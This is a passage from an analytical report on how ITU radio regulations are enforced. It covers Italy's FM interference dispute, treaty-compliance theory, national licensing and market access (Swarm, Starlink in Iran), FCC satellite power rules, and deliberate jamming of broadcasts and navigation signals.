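Other gaps make it look more successful. Some administrations lack the equipment to monitor short-wave frequencies, so they may be unable to trace a foreign signal or complete the form. Others may decide that a complaint is not worth the trouble. Until at least late 2022, the Bureau received terrestrial reports by email, fax and even post, and delays led it to develop an online system. Between 2005 and late 2022, 107 administrations were involved in cases, either as the cause or as the victim, according to ITU News. It is very unlikely that the other 86 members all went those 17 years without interference.

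Some evidence does not depend on governments' complaints. Volunteers for the International Amateur Radio Union, which represents radio hobbyists, log other services' transmissions in amateur bands and try to identify their sources. The union said in its newsletter that it expected to encounter many more such transmissions during the year (IARU, 2026). Governments do not notify amateur stations to the ITU, so this interference cannot affect any statistic based on the Master Register.

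The ITU's monitoring programmes also find signals that nobody has complained about. Since 1987, stations have monitored a narrow band at 406 megahertz reserved for emergency beacons, where any other transmission could mask a distress signal. They sent the Bureau 154 observations from this band in 2016.

### A share that is always high

ITU also measures success as the share of spectrum or assignments free from harmful interference. *The Results Framework of the draft ITU Strategic Plan 2024-2027* (Tomimura, 2024) defines two such indicators but gives no values for them. The satellite indicator is the percentage of assigned spectrum free from *reported* harmful interference, and the indicator for terrestrial services is the percentage of assignments in the Master Register free from it.

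These shares would probably be close to 100 per cent even if the rules were working badly. If 10,000 of the 2.6 million terrestrial assignments suffered harmful interference, 99.6 per cent would still be free from it. If 20,000 did, the share would fall only to 99.2 per cent. The indicator also gives a small relay the same weight as a transmitter that serves a capital city.

Disused entries inflate the terrestrial figure, because a station that no longer exists cannot suffer interference. ITU has noted that upkeep of the register includes deleting such entries and correcting recorded details that no longer match the real station. But the effect is small, since even if a quarter of the terrestrial entries in the example were disused, the share among working stations would still be 99.5 per cent. Unreported interference and stations outside the register could matter much more, and nobody can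 correct for them without independent measurements.

ITU is reconsidering the measure for its next strategic plan. A working group has proposed making the avoidance of harmful interference a separate target and suggested asking advisory groups and other experts for recommendations.

### Italy's FM stations

Italy's dispute with its neighbours over FM radio is one of the clearest failures of the radio rules, but it would hardly show up in a statistic of this kind. The dispute does not involve armed forces. In Geneva in 1984, countries in Europe and nearby regions adopted a plan, known as GE84, that divided up the FM band. Italy licensed FM stations outside the plan without coordinating them, and for about two decades Italian stations have interfered with broadcasts in neighbouring countries, including Croatia, France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland.

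Italy has solved a similar problem before. By the end of 2016 it had switched off television transmissions on 61 frequencies that were interfering with services abroad. According to ITU, this took three years of legal, financial and regulatory work.

Italy tried to persuade FM radio broadcasters to give up their licences in return for compensation. A Bureau official told the Board that, as she understood it, Italy had chosen this voluntary approach because of difficulties with its legal framework and courts. Italy has since dropped the scheme and says it will adopt binding measures.

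Pressure from the European Commission seems to have caused the change. The Commission opened an infringement procedure over the FM interference and sent Italy a formal notice. If Italy's response does not satisfy the Commission, it can take Italy to court, and Italy could face heavy fines. Italy sent the Commission an action plan, but the Bureau had not seen it when the Board met in March. Chantal Beaumier, the Board member who had objected to Italy's wish to register the stations, regretted that Italy had produced a serious plan only after the Commission pressed it.

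The plan had achieved little by the Board's next meeting, which ended on 3 July. Italy had described its aims and principles but had still not given the Board a concrete method. Administrations had detected new cases of FM interference, and Italy was still putting digital radio stations into service on uncoordinated frequencies. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records the Board's deep disappointment at the glaring lack of progress.

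France also reported that Italy had temporarily suspended the two countries' work on FM because of the infringement procedure. The procedure had given Italy a reason to act, but it also interrupted some of the direct cooperation that Article 15 depends on. The Board reminded Italy that the procedure did not release it from its obligations under the ITU treaties.

Italy has complaints too. It wants a more balanced distribution of frequencies that would let it register a reasonable number of extra stations, and it has found differences between its neighbours' actual stations and their entries in the 1984 plan. The Board urged all the administrations to make their stations match the plan or amend it. But it told Italy that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to respect or implement the agreement, not from a lack of cooperation by its neighbours. The countries were due to meet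 again in France on 15 and 16 September.

### Why the neighbours could not make Italy stop

A state that causes interference but receives none has no reason to stop, and Italy seems to be in that position. At the Board's meetings in March and July 2026, the complaints about existing interference came from Italy's neighbours, while Italy complained about the plan and the technical details of the neighbours' stations. Only measurements on both sides could show how unequal the interference is.

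If Croatia retaliated by raising its own transmitters' power, it would break the same treaty. The Italian stations that lost listeners might also not be the ones interfering with Croatia, in which case their owners could not end the dispute.

The Italian government does have that power, but it would bear the political and financial burden of using it. Owners who lose a licence can complain, vote and go to court in Italy, while the listeners who would benefit are in other countries. Compensation reduces the owners' resistance, but the Italian treasury has to pay it. A government may therefore prefer to keep receiving critical letters from Geneva, even for two decades. The Director addressed the latest letter to the foreign minister, and a department of the industry ministry replied.

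Neighbours can also respond by withholding agreement on something else that Italy wants. This has happened to some extent, as Italy's use of the two digital channels is one reason why the countries around the Adriatic and Ionian seas have not completed an agreement on digital radio. But the delay also hurts the neighbours, because the agreement is meant to relieve crowding in the FM band by encouraging broadcasters to move to digital. Italy may therefore not take the threat seriously.

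Switzerland may soon provide a test of whether states settle more readily when interference is mutual. It had planned to switch off its FM transmitters by the end of 2026, but after listener numbers fell sharply, it now intends to bring FM back in 2027. The Bureau told the Board that this could renew interference between Swiss and Italian stations. If the interference affects Italian listeners as well, Italy should have more reason to settle with Switzerland than with Croatia. Quick progress with Switzerland alone would suggest that mutual interference matters, although the Commission's procedure could make the comparison harder to interpret.

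### What high compliance would prove

Even a perfect count of violations would not show whether the rules change what states do. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally try to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate agreements that suit them and because reconsidering every obligation each time it applies would take a lot of effort. When states fail, it is usually because the rule is unclear, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or change takes time. On this view, states need clarification and help more than punishment.

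George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little of states. For example, almost all drivers would keep to a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour. They called a treaty deep if it required states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. States usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. If states comply without any threat of punishment, the treaty may be shallow.

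Satellite rules offer good examples of the unclear obligations Chayes and Chayes had in mind. A resolution from the 2023 conference limits how far some satellites may stray from their notified orbits. It uses distances from the centre of the Earth but gives no value for the Earth's radius, and operators found that their values differed by up to 20 kilometres. The Bureau published guidance, and operators can now follow the rule consistently.

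The case of China's CENTISPACE-2 system involved a technical failure and an unclear rule, which punishing China would not have made clearer. The first satellite was supposed to operate at 975 kilometres but stayed at about 700 because its propulsion failed. Ten later satellites did not get close enough to the notified altitude until 7 January 2026, almost four months after the deadline. No rule specified how close they had to be, and China had explained the delay in detail. The Board accepted the system and recorded the day of the deadline as its first day of use.

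The Italian case fits their account less well. Difficulties with courts and licences limit a state's capacity to comply, and they may explain a delay of several years. But Italy cleared 61 television frequencies in three years, which showed that it could overcome such difficulties. It also kept putting uncoordinated digital stations into service while promising to solve the FM problem. For most of the two decades, Italy probably could have complied but found it too expensive.

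This is what Downs and his colleagues would expect. To comply with the 1984 plan, Italy would have to close stations that serve its own listeners for the sake of listeners abroad, and nobody could punish it until the Commission stepped in. By contrast, many of the Regulations' requirements are easy to accept. States need not notify many of the stations that cannot interfere with anyone abroad, No. 4.4 lets them depart from the frequency table on certain conditions, and Article 48 exempts military radio. These exceptions make compliance more common by reducing what states have to do.

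The deadlines for satellites require more of states. Australia asked for two more years to bring frequencies into use with the Optus-11 satellite, which manufacturing problems had delayed by four years. In July 2026 the Board refused, because the operator had knowingly chosen a complex satellite on a new and unproven platform. The deadlines fall in May 2027 and January 2028, but Optus-11 will not reach its position before 2029. Unless Australia finds another satellite in time, it stands to lose frequencies it wants to keep.

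The ITU can enforce this rule itself by deleting entries. At the same meeting, the Board cancelled the assignments of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, after China did not respond to a request and two reminders to prove that the network was still operating. Compliance with the deadlines is therefore weak evidence that states make sacrifices without enforcement.

Italy's closure of television transmitters is the best evidence against the sceptics, because it was costly and the ITU could not have forced it. But a Bureau official recalled in March 2026 that the Commission had once taken similar action over an earlier interference problem. If she meant the television case, Italy may have had a reason other than the ITU rules to comply then too.

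The record therefore supports Downs and his colleagues where a government must restrict its own stations mainly for a neighbour's benefit. Their argument is less useful where both sides would suffer from interference, because a rule can then change what states do without tempting them to cheat. In the earlier example with two equally good channels, two states that chose at random would collide half the time, and each would get 1.5 on average. A list of who uses which channel doubles that to 3, and neither state would gain by ignoring it. If all neighbouring states were in this position, nearly all would comply without punishment, and the rules would still do a great deal of good.

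## How much of the work is done by national licences and market access?

The Radio Regulations bind states, but companies and private individuals own most of the world's transmitters, so a government that wants to follow the rules has to make them follow the rules too. No. 18.1 of the Regulations therefore forbids any private person or company to set up or operate a transmitting station without a licence that conforms to the Regulations, issued by the government responsible for the station. Anyone who transmits without one usually breaks national law too, so a national authority can fine them or seize the equipment, which the ITU cannot do.

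France depended on such an authority in early 2026. Somebody in Iraq was relaying their own traffic through gaps between the signals on a Eutelsat satellite, which interfered with the legitimate signals on either side. France traced the source but had no power to act in Iraq. According to the ITU's minutes of the Board's March meeting, Iraq never answered France's reports, but it took action and the interference stopped on 27 February.

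### What a licence requires

In the United States, private operators apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a licence. Under the FCC's Part 25 rules, a satellite company must supply the technical data for the ITU filing and take responsibility for the ITU's fees. The company has no guarantee of protection from interference by foreign stations until the FCC has completed coordination with their governments. The FCC can also add licence conditions to make coordination possible. For example, if it agrees with another state that a satellite will use half its planned power, it can make that limit binding on the company.

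The FCC has adopted Part 100, a new framework for satellites, but it had not taken effect by early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *FCC's Spectrum Abundance Report And Order* (2026).

French law ties authorisations to the ITU more explicitly. Article L. 97-2 of the French code on posts and electronic communications requires a company to get an authorisation before it uses satellite frequencies that France has filed with the ITU. The company must show that it can control every station using those frequencies, including ground stations. It must also keep to the technical details that France notified and to France's coordination agreements with other states, even those made after the authorisation. Operating without an authorisation can lead to six months in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros. The fine is tiny compared with the price of a satellite, so the threat of losing the authorisation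 probably matters more.

### The Swarm launch of 2018

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the FCC in 2017 for permission to test four satellites, each about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The FCC refused in December because it doubted the American tracking network could reliably follow such small objects, which would make collisions harder to avoid. The next month, an Indian rocket carried the satellites into orbit anyway, and they exchanged signals with ground stations in the US state of Georgia.

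In a December 2018 settlement, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, accept an extended period of FCC oversight and notify the FCC before future launches. The FCC had also found that the company tested equipment without permission, including radio links between weather balloons and the ground. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that the penalty was large enough to deter others but thought the bad publicity would deter them.

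The FCC's refusal had not stopped Swarm's launch, and the agency could not bring the satellites back. It had power over Swarm mainly because the company needed more licences to build a business. A company that wanted only one short experiment would have had less to lose. During the investigation the FCC withdrew permission for Swarm's next satellites, and in 2019, after the settlement, it licensed a network of 150.

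Interference played little part in the case. The FCC had refused Swarm a licence because of the risk of collisions, and no foreign operator is known to have complained about Swarm's signals. Swarm therefore had no reason to expect that its service would suffer if it ignored the refusal. The case also shows that a government can use radio licences to enforce rules that have little to do with frequencies.

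### Permission to serve a country

A satellite operator also needs permission, called market access, to serve other countries. Its own government can license the satellite, but each country licenses the ground stations and customer terminals that transmit from its territory, and many also require a licence to sell the service.

In April 2026, for example, the FCC let AST SpaceMobile, an American company, use five narrow channels in an amateur radio band to control its satellites in emergencies. ARRL's *FCC Approves Limited Emergency Use of 70 cm Band by AST SpaceMobile* (2026) reports that the permission covers links with five ground stations, all outside the United States, and that the country responsible for each station must also authorise the links. Each country can therefore block the use of its station despite the FCC's approval.

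A country can also refuse market access to an operator that has not coordinated its satellites, or grant it on condition that the operator protects particular satellites. Under its Part 25 rules, the FCC can consider a foreign low-orbit system alongside American ones if it is already operating, has a licence from another country or is in the ITU's coordination process. A company can therefore apply before it has completed coordination, but it has to enter the process somewhere.

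A refusal costs an operator more in a larger market. Suppose an operator could save 10 million euros by skipping coordination, and expects to earn 5 million a year in one country for 15 years. If it discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, that market is worth about 38 million today, and a 27 per cent chance of losing it would outweigh the saving. If the country were worth only half a million a year, the operator would lose less than 4 million even if refusal were certain. A small country can therefore deter an operator only if other countries are likely to refuse it too.

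Countries also control market access for reasons unrelated to coordination. In December 2026, EU telecommunications ministers backed a plan to reserve at least two thirds of a satellite band around 2 GHz for European operators. Viasat and EchoStar, both American, now hold the licences. Non-European companies, including SpaceX, could compete for the remaining third. Punto Informatico's *Servizi mobile via satellite nel 2027* lists security, technological sovereignty and competitiveness among the plan's aims. According to 24hod.sk's *EÚ chce získať väčšiu kontrolu nad satelitnou komunikáciou aj napriek odporu USA* (2026), the ministers still have to agree on the rules with the European Parliament, and the American ambassador to the EU has warned of possible retaliation. An operator that has followed every ITU procedure may therefore still be shut out of a market, which makes access a less reliable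 reward for compliance.

### Do lenders and insurers check?

Lenders might also enforce the rules by refusing to finance a satellite whose frequencies are in doubt. There is some indirect evidence that they consider this risk. Satellite companies listed in the United States routinely warn investors in their annual reports that they could lose the use of frequencies if ITU coordination fails. In July 2023, the trade publication Space Intel Report reported that the ITU had approved a request from Rivada, a company planning a broadband network, and that "focus now shifts to financing". This sequence is consistent with lenders waiting for the decision, but it does not show that any of them made approval a condition. Loan contracts are usually private, so outsiders cannot easily check how often they require recorded rights.

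The case for insurers is weaker. Space insurance mainly covers failed launches and satellites that break down, and policies commonly exclude losses from radio interference. An insurer that doesn't cover interference has little reason to ask whether the operator has completed coordination.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects customers through small dishes that people can carry across a border. Iran has never licensed it, but smugglers have brought in an estimated 50,000 dishes (Tirone, 2026, *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law*), and protesters used them to coordinate while the authorities blacked out other communications.

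Iran took the matter to the Board in March 2023. Its complaint was mainly against Norway, which had filed with the ITU for the satellite systems that Starlink used. The United States was an associated administration. Iran wanted the Starlink terminals in its territory switched off because they were transmitting without a licence. It did not claim that Starlink was interfering with other services.

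Resolution 22 of the World Radiocommunication Conference divides responsibility for such cases. A ground station may transmit from a country only with that country's permission. That country must do what it can to stop unauthorised terminals on its territory. The state that filed for the satellites must limit their use to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable", and must cooperate as far as possible when another country reports a violation.

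The United States and Norway first replied that SpaceX had not authorised the use and that the Iranian government might be the user, according to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*. Iran then gave the Board more details of its tests. It said the terminals had entered the country illegally and used subscriptions registered to addresses abroad.

According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, which collects the Board's decisions, Norway and the United States said SpaceX's contracts and account checks kept people in unlicensed countries from getting the service. SpaceX had also disabled every terminal that Iran identified. But the United States said it was not feasible for an operator to verify the location of every terminal.

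The Board was not convinced, because Starlink showed users in Iran a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could detect their location. It decided that contractual restrictions were not enough. Once Iran had reported unauthorised use, SpaceX and the filing state had to act, though SpaceX did not have to track every terminal in the world or remove Iran from its coverage. In November 2025 the Board noted that SpaceX had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area. Norway still refused to make SpaceX comply unless the rules explicitly required it.

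In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was violating the Regulations and Resolution 22. Norway had not replied, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate and rewriting what states had agreed. By then the United States had brought into use its own satellite frequencies supporting Starlink, so the Board addressed it as a filing state too. The Board strongly urged both governments to have SpaceX disable the terminals immediately. Iran had asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments, but the Board concluded it had no authority to do so.

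Neither government had replied by the Board's next meeting, which ended on 3 July. ITU's summary of that meeting shows that the Board repeated its requests and its conclusion about suspension. The Board will include the problem in its report to the 2027 conference. In October 2026 Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador to protest, according to *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* in the Tehran Times.

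The American and Norwegian legal argument has some force, because the Board said in July 2025 that Resolution 22 only implied the duty to use every available means, and some governments have since proposed making it explicit. But the claim that SpaceX could not practically do more is hard to believe after it switched off 2,500 terminals elsewhere. Iran also weakened its position by giving the Board no details of its own efforts to find the terminals.

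Operators normally have their own reasons to stop unauthorised use. Alexandre Vallet, the head of the Bureau's space department, told the Board in March that unauthorised terminals usually connect to a service the operator sells legally in the same country. The operator loses money and its reputation may suffer, so it cooperates with the two governments, usually without the Bureau intervening. SpaceX has no licensed service to protect in Iran, and if the terminals there run on paid subscriptions registered abroad, it would lose customers by disabling them.

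Iran also has little to withhold. It cannot threaten to revoke a licence it never granted, and offering one would give its population the uncensored connection it wants to prevent. It could object when Norway or the United States asks to coordinate a new satellite, but either country could still insist on an entry in the Master Register. Iran has instead turned to disrupting the signals. The Tehran Times article *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* reports an Iranian official's claim that the country disrupted about 80 per cent of Starlink's data packets in Iran during unrest in December.

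### Choosing a filing state

SpaceX is an American company, but it used Norwegian filings. Globalstar, also American, has a fleet licensed through France, according to *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time* (Forrester, 2026). An operator may choose a foreign state because that state has an earlier filing to offer, charges lower fees or works faster. It may also want lighter supervision, like shipowners who register their ships in countries with weak rules. Companies rarely say which of these reasons decided their choice.

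A lenient government cannot free an operator from the ITU's own deadlines. Liechtenstein filed for a low-orbit satellite system called 3ECOM-1. In 2023, when Rivada planned to use the filing, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board waived the first deadline for launching part of the system. By 2026 another company, Open Cosmos, was using the filing and needed more time to meet the second deadline. In July the Board asked for proof that the satellites would have been ready if a rocket failure had not disrupted the plan, and for an explanation of why the plan had changed since 2023. In November the ITU granted Open Cosmos an extension but halved the permitted size of its network, according to Space Intel Report.

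Market access rules also limit what an operator can gain by filing through a lenient state. A company that wants customers in Germany and Brazil needs permission from both, whichever government filed for its satellites. But a company that only takes pictures of the Earth may need only a few ground stations to receive the images, so it can choose countries with light licensing requirements.

The Starlink dispute is weak evidence that SpaceX gained by choosing Norway, since the United States has taken much the same position. But it suggests that a complaint becomes harder to pursue when one country has filed for a system and another regulates its operator. Iran told the Board that it had difficulty corresponding with both countries.

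### When a large market changes its own rules

A government can also weaken the rules by changing its licence requirements. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's regularly pass near the line between a ground dish and the geostationary satellite it points at. Article 22 of the Radio Regulations therefore limits the total power that a low-orbit system's satellites may deliver to such a dish, giving more weight to signals from directions in which the dish is more sensitive. States developed these limits in the late 1990s.

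On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to replace the ITU's power limits on low-orbit satellite systems for service in the United States, in three frequency ranges between 10.7 and 20.2 GHz. The new rules are based on how much a low-orbit system degrades a geostationary satellite's service, according to DLA Piper's *FCC modernizes satellite spectrum-sharing rules* (2026). Operators of both kinds of satellite must also coordinate in good faith.

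The FCC argued in a fact sheet, *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), that the old limits forced low-orbit operators to protect geostationary satellites more than necessary. When it announced the vote, the FCC said the change could bring over $2 billion in economic benefits and up to seven times as much satellite broadband capacity (FCC, 2026). The capacity estimate needs some caution because Amazon, which is building a low-orbit network and stands to benefit, gave the FCC a similar figure for its own system.

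Operators of geostationary satellites, including Viasat, opposed relaxing the limits. They had designed their networks around the protection the limits gave them. A power limit is also easier to check before launch, whereas the effect on service depends on assumptions about weather, dishes and modems. A limit on each system may not be enough, because harm can add up. If three low-orbit systems each reduced a geostationary link's capacity by 3 per cent, the link would lose nearly 9 per cent in total.

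The change need not violate the treaty, because No. 22.5CA of the Regulations allows systems to exceed the power limits on the territory of any country that agrees. The United States can therefore accept more interference at home. Canada and Mexico keep the old protection unless they agree too, so operators have to control their beams near those borders.

Supporters now want to change the rules elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026) describes a campaign by two American think tanks to get the international limits revised at the 2027 conference in Shanghai. This is difficult because the conference has no agenda item on the subject. One of the campaigners expected Brazil to object because it has invested heavily in a national geostationary system. A former adviser to SES and Eutelsat thought China might support the change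 to benefit its own low-orbit networks.

By the time of the conference, SpaceX and Amazon may have up to a year of experience operating under the American rules. If they have caused no serious interference, the United States will have better evidence than calculations alone. It will also have companies already earning money under the new system. A small country could also relax the limits on its own territory, but few operators would redesign a network to take advantage of it.

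### How much is self-enforcing

A regulator can punish a company for breaching its licence, so the company's compliance is not self-enforcing. But no outside authority makes governments such as those of Norway and the United States license transmitters in accordance with the Regulations, except in special cases such as the European Commission's pressure on Italy.

Governments would license transmitters even without a treaty, because domestic stations interfere with each other too. Once a government has a regulator and inspectors, adding the ITU's conditions to its licences takes relatively little extra work. In return, its operators get recorded rights that other countries take into account. This exchange can be self-enforcing between states, but it depends on each state enforcing the rules domestically.

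Market access can also fit the definition, since other states impose the loss themselves, but only if they benefit from refusing access. A country with its own satellite gains by keeping out a rival that might interfere with it. A poor country with no satellites and slow internet may gain more by admitting the rival, even if this weakens the rules for everyone else. Countries that already have satellites will therefore tend to be the most willing to refuse.

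If governments stopped enforcing licences, even stations with services to protect would probably suffer interference, as American broadcasters did in 1926. If governments kept licensing but dropped the ITU's conditions, neighbouring countries with equally vulnerable services would probably still coordinate. Radio telescopes, latecomers and countries like Iran, whose complaint has nothing to do with interference, would have much less protection.

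## Why do the incentives fail against deliberate jamming?

Two broadcasters who use the same frequency by mistake both want the interference to stop. A jammer transmits to block someone else's signal, so it wants the interference. National licensing rarely helps, because the jammer is often the government that issues the licences, or its armed forces.

Suppose a broadcaster can use either of two channels, and a jammer can block one at a time. Getting through is worth 3 to the broadcaster, and blocking the programme is worth 3 to the jammer. The table lists the broadcaster's result first.

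| | Jammer on channel 1 | Jammer on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster on channel 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Broadcaster on channel 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

Jamming has no outcome that suits both sides. When the jammer is on the broadcaster's channel, the broadcaster wants to move, and once it has moved, the jammer wants to follow. Game theorists call this matching pennies. A published list of frequencies helps broadcasters avoid each other, but it also helps a jammer find its target. The broadcaster can choose at random between two channels and get through half the time, or use more channels than the jammer can cover. During the Cold War, Western stations sent the same programme on many short-wave frequencies at once. The Soviet Union jammed many of these broadcasts, with interruptions, until 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided to tolerate foreign news.

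A victim could threaten to interfere in return, but this deters a jammer only if it values one of its own services more than blocking the victim's. Governments mostly jam to keep foreign broadcasts from their own people or to protect themselves in a war, and they tend to value both aims very highly.

### What the rules forbid

No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations forbids all stations to send superfluous signals, false or misleading signals, or signals without identification. Jamming falls under superfluous signals, and spoofing falls under false ones. A spoofing transmitter imitates a real signal so that a receiver, such as a ship's, calculates the wrong position. The Radio Regulations Board has called both practices a direct contravention of No. 15.1, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*, a public page that collects the Board's decisions on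 the subject.

Engineers can sometimes tell jamming from other interference by decoding the signal. France did this with the signal from Iraq that disturbed a Eutelsat satellite in early 2026, and found that it carried someone's communications. The interference was a side effect that no government had a reason to want, which may be why Iraq acted on it.

The rules are stricter where lives are at risk. No. 15.28 calls for "absolute international protection" of distress and flight safety frequencies, and governments commit to act immediately when they learn of harmful interference with them. These protections cover global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, because aircraft and ships depend on them.

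A government that jams a foreign signal only within its own borders, by contrast, may not be breaking international law. Alexandre Vallet of the Bureau mentioned news reports in March 2026 that Iran was jamming Starlink reception on its territory. According to ITU's minutes, he said international law did not, strictly speaking, prohibit this. His view is hard to reconcile with the wording of No. 15.1, which applies to all stations. But Article 45 of the Constitution protects the services of other states, and a state need not allow a foreign service on its territory at all.

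### The military exemption

Under Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". But under the next paragraph, No. 203, military stations must, so far as possible, observe the rules on helping ships and aircraft in distress, on preventing harmful interference, and on the frequencies and types of signal they use. If they also carry public messages or provide another service that the Regulations govern, they must in general follow the rules for that service.

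The 1906 convention had treated warships in much the same way. The weakness is the phrase "so far as possible", because an army decides for itself what is possible and Article 48 gives the ITU no power to check.

Governments also use Article 48 to avoid scrutiny in matters unrelated to jamming. In 2024 Germany asked the Bureau to examine whether Italy had resumed using the frequencies of two military satellite networks, and Italy invoked the article.

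Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports the view of Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that ITU rules exclude military uses of radio and so largely stop where military activity begins. This fairly describes what happens in practice, but it overstates the exemption in the treaty, because No. 203 applies specifically to military stations. The Board also reads the treaty more strictly. In July 2025 it stated that a war between two countries could not justify either one ignoring its ITU obligations to other countries and endangering lives there.

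### Keeping foreign broadcasts out

Satellite television gave governments a new kind of broadcast to block. A ground station can send a strong signal up to the satellite on the broadcaster's frequency. The satellite amplifies whatever it receives and sends it back down, so viewers lose the channel across the satellite's whole coverage area. They may also lose other channels that share the same equipment on the satellite. A government that wants to keep a programme from its own citizens can therefore block it in dozens of other countries.

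After Iran's disputed presidential election in June 2009, somebody on Iranian territory began jamming Persian-language channels on Eutelsat satellites, including the BBC's. France, which had filed for the satellites, complained to the ITU. In March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find the source and eliminate it with the highest priority, but the jamming went on. The 2012 World Radiocommunication Conference then strengthened governments' duty to act against violations by stations under their authority. That autumn Eutelsat was still complaining of jamming from Iran.

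Iran did have something to lose, because its state broadcaster used Eutelsat satellites to reach viewers abroad. But for three years, Iran jammed other channels on those satellites while its own stayed on the air. Eutelsat removed Iran's channels only in October 2012, citing European Union sanctions. The EU had sanctioned the broadcaster's head over human rights abuses, so jamming was at most part of the reason. Eutelsat could have removed the channels much earlier, but it would have lost a paying customer, and the Iranian government might have kept jamming the BBC anyway.

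Jamming is harder to prove on short wave, where signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can come from thousands of kilometres away. Britain has complained for several years about interference with BBC broadcasts. In March 2026 it told the Board that its technical data clearly placed the source in China. China replied that it had monitored three of the frequencies, including 15,295 kilohertz, and heard only the BBC, whose transmitters it traced to Madagascar and Oman. It asked Britain for audio recordings and for the times and duration of the interference.

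Britain refused to hold talks until China acknowledged the problem, while China wanted talks without preconditions. Board member Chantal Beaumier pointed out that the two sides had not monitored at the same times, so both reports could be accurate if the interference came and went. Someone jamming a signal can also try to avoid detection by switching off the transmitter when they expect monitoring.

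Britain asked about an independent monitoring campaign. Such campaigns are expensive because at least three stations, preferably in different regions, have to listen at exactly the same times for three weeks. A campaign in 2021 identified interference on about 70 per cent of the frequencies it monitored. As of 2026, Britain's latest report concerned only one frequency. At the 2021 rate, a new campaign would have about a 30 per cent chance of identifying no interference on that frequency. With three frequencies, the chance of identifying none on any of them would be under 3 per cent, if the results were independent.

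Evidence of jamming also goes out of date quickly. China called the 2021 results irrelevant because they concerned frequencies no longer in use. A short-wave broadcaster may have moved to its next seasonal frequency before the Board identifies who is jamming it.

ITU reported after the Board's meeting in early July that Britain had monitored the frequency in its complaint, 15,295 kilohertz, every day from 26 March 2026 and detected no interference. The Board thanked both governments for their goodwill. The jammer may have stopped because of the attention, lost interest in this broadcast or moved to another frequency. China never accepted that there had been a jammer on its territory, so it did not have to explain why the interference ended.

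### Satellites and the war in Ukraine

In 2024 France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden complained to the ITU about interference with satellites they had filed for. They traced the interference to Russian ground stations around Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. In one case, BabyTV viewers saw pictures of the war in Ukraine. Some of the satellites also carried Ukrainian television, so the interference was probably meant to serve both the war and censorship.

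The Board asked Russia to stop, with mixed results. France told the Bureau that its operators had reported no interference since March 2025. Luxembourg wrote in January 2026 that its case had ended, and asked Russia to name a contact point for any future ones. The Bureau tried to arrange a meeting, but Russia had not replied by late March. French, Russian and Swedish delegations had met by November 2025, according to ITU's list of documents for the Board. Sweden got a contact point, but the interference with its satellite Astra 4A continued.

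This record is better than in the Baltic navigation cases, although it is unclear whether the Board's decisions had much to do with it. Satellite jamming stops when the jammer changes targets, and an operator can also make its satellite harder to jam or move a channel elsewhere.

Russia has also complained to the Board, saying that since January 2025 someone in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming Yamal 402, a Russian satellite that carries television and commercial communications. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to comply with No. 15.1 and Article 45. Ukraine had not answered the Bureau's earlier letters, and Vallet thought a reply was unlikely because the two countries were at war.

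In the repeated games between neighbouring stations, fear of retaliation keeps both sides to their agreement. If Russia's account is right, both sides here are already jamming and neither has stopped. Each may gain more from jamming the enemy than it loses from being jammed, and a country fighting for territory has little reason to worry about what its enemy will agree to at the next frequency negotiation.

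But Russia still filed its complaint on the ITU's standard form and pointed out that the Master Register contained the satellite's frequencies. It wants protection for its own satellites under the rules it is accused of breaking. Countries outside the war could in principle use this as leverage, for example by doing only the minimum the Regulations require when Russia requests coordination. They would risk losing Russia's cooperation on their own satellites.

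### Navigation signals around the Baltic

GNSS signals are easy to jam because they are extremely weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres from the satellites. A simple antenna on the ground receives about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts from a GPS satellite. With a clear line of sight, the same antenna would receive P × (λ / 4πd)² from a jammer, where P is the jammer's power, λ is the wavelength (about 0.19 metres for the main GPS signal) and d is the distance. A 10-watt jammer 100 kilometres away would therefore deliver about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ watts, some 1,600 times as much as the satellite. An aircraft's antenna points upwards, which reduces the jammer's advantage, but a military jammer can use far more than 10 watts.

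Jamming also reaches farther at high altitude. An aircraft flying at 10 kilometres is in direct view of transmitters up to about 400 kilometres away, while the horizon hides them from a car or ship after a few dozen kilometres. A jammer that protects a power station against low-flying drones can therefore interfere with airliners over several other countries. In spring 2024 the airline Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month, until the airport had a way to guide aircraft in without GPS.

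Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have brought the interference to the Board. In March 2025 the Board noted that measurements had located the source in Russia, and urged Russia to act. By July the interference had spread to a larger area and begun to affect mobile phone networks. The Board recorded that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure. It expressed grave concern and strongly urged Russia to stop, and urged it again in November.

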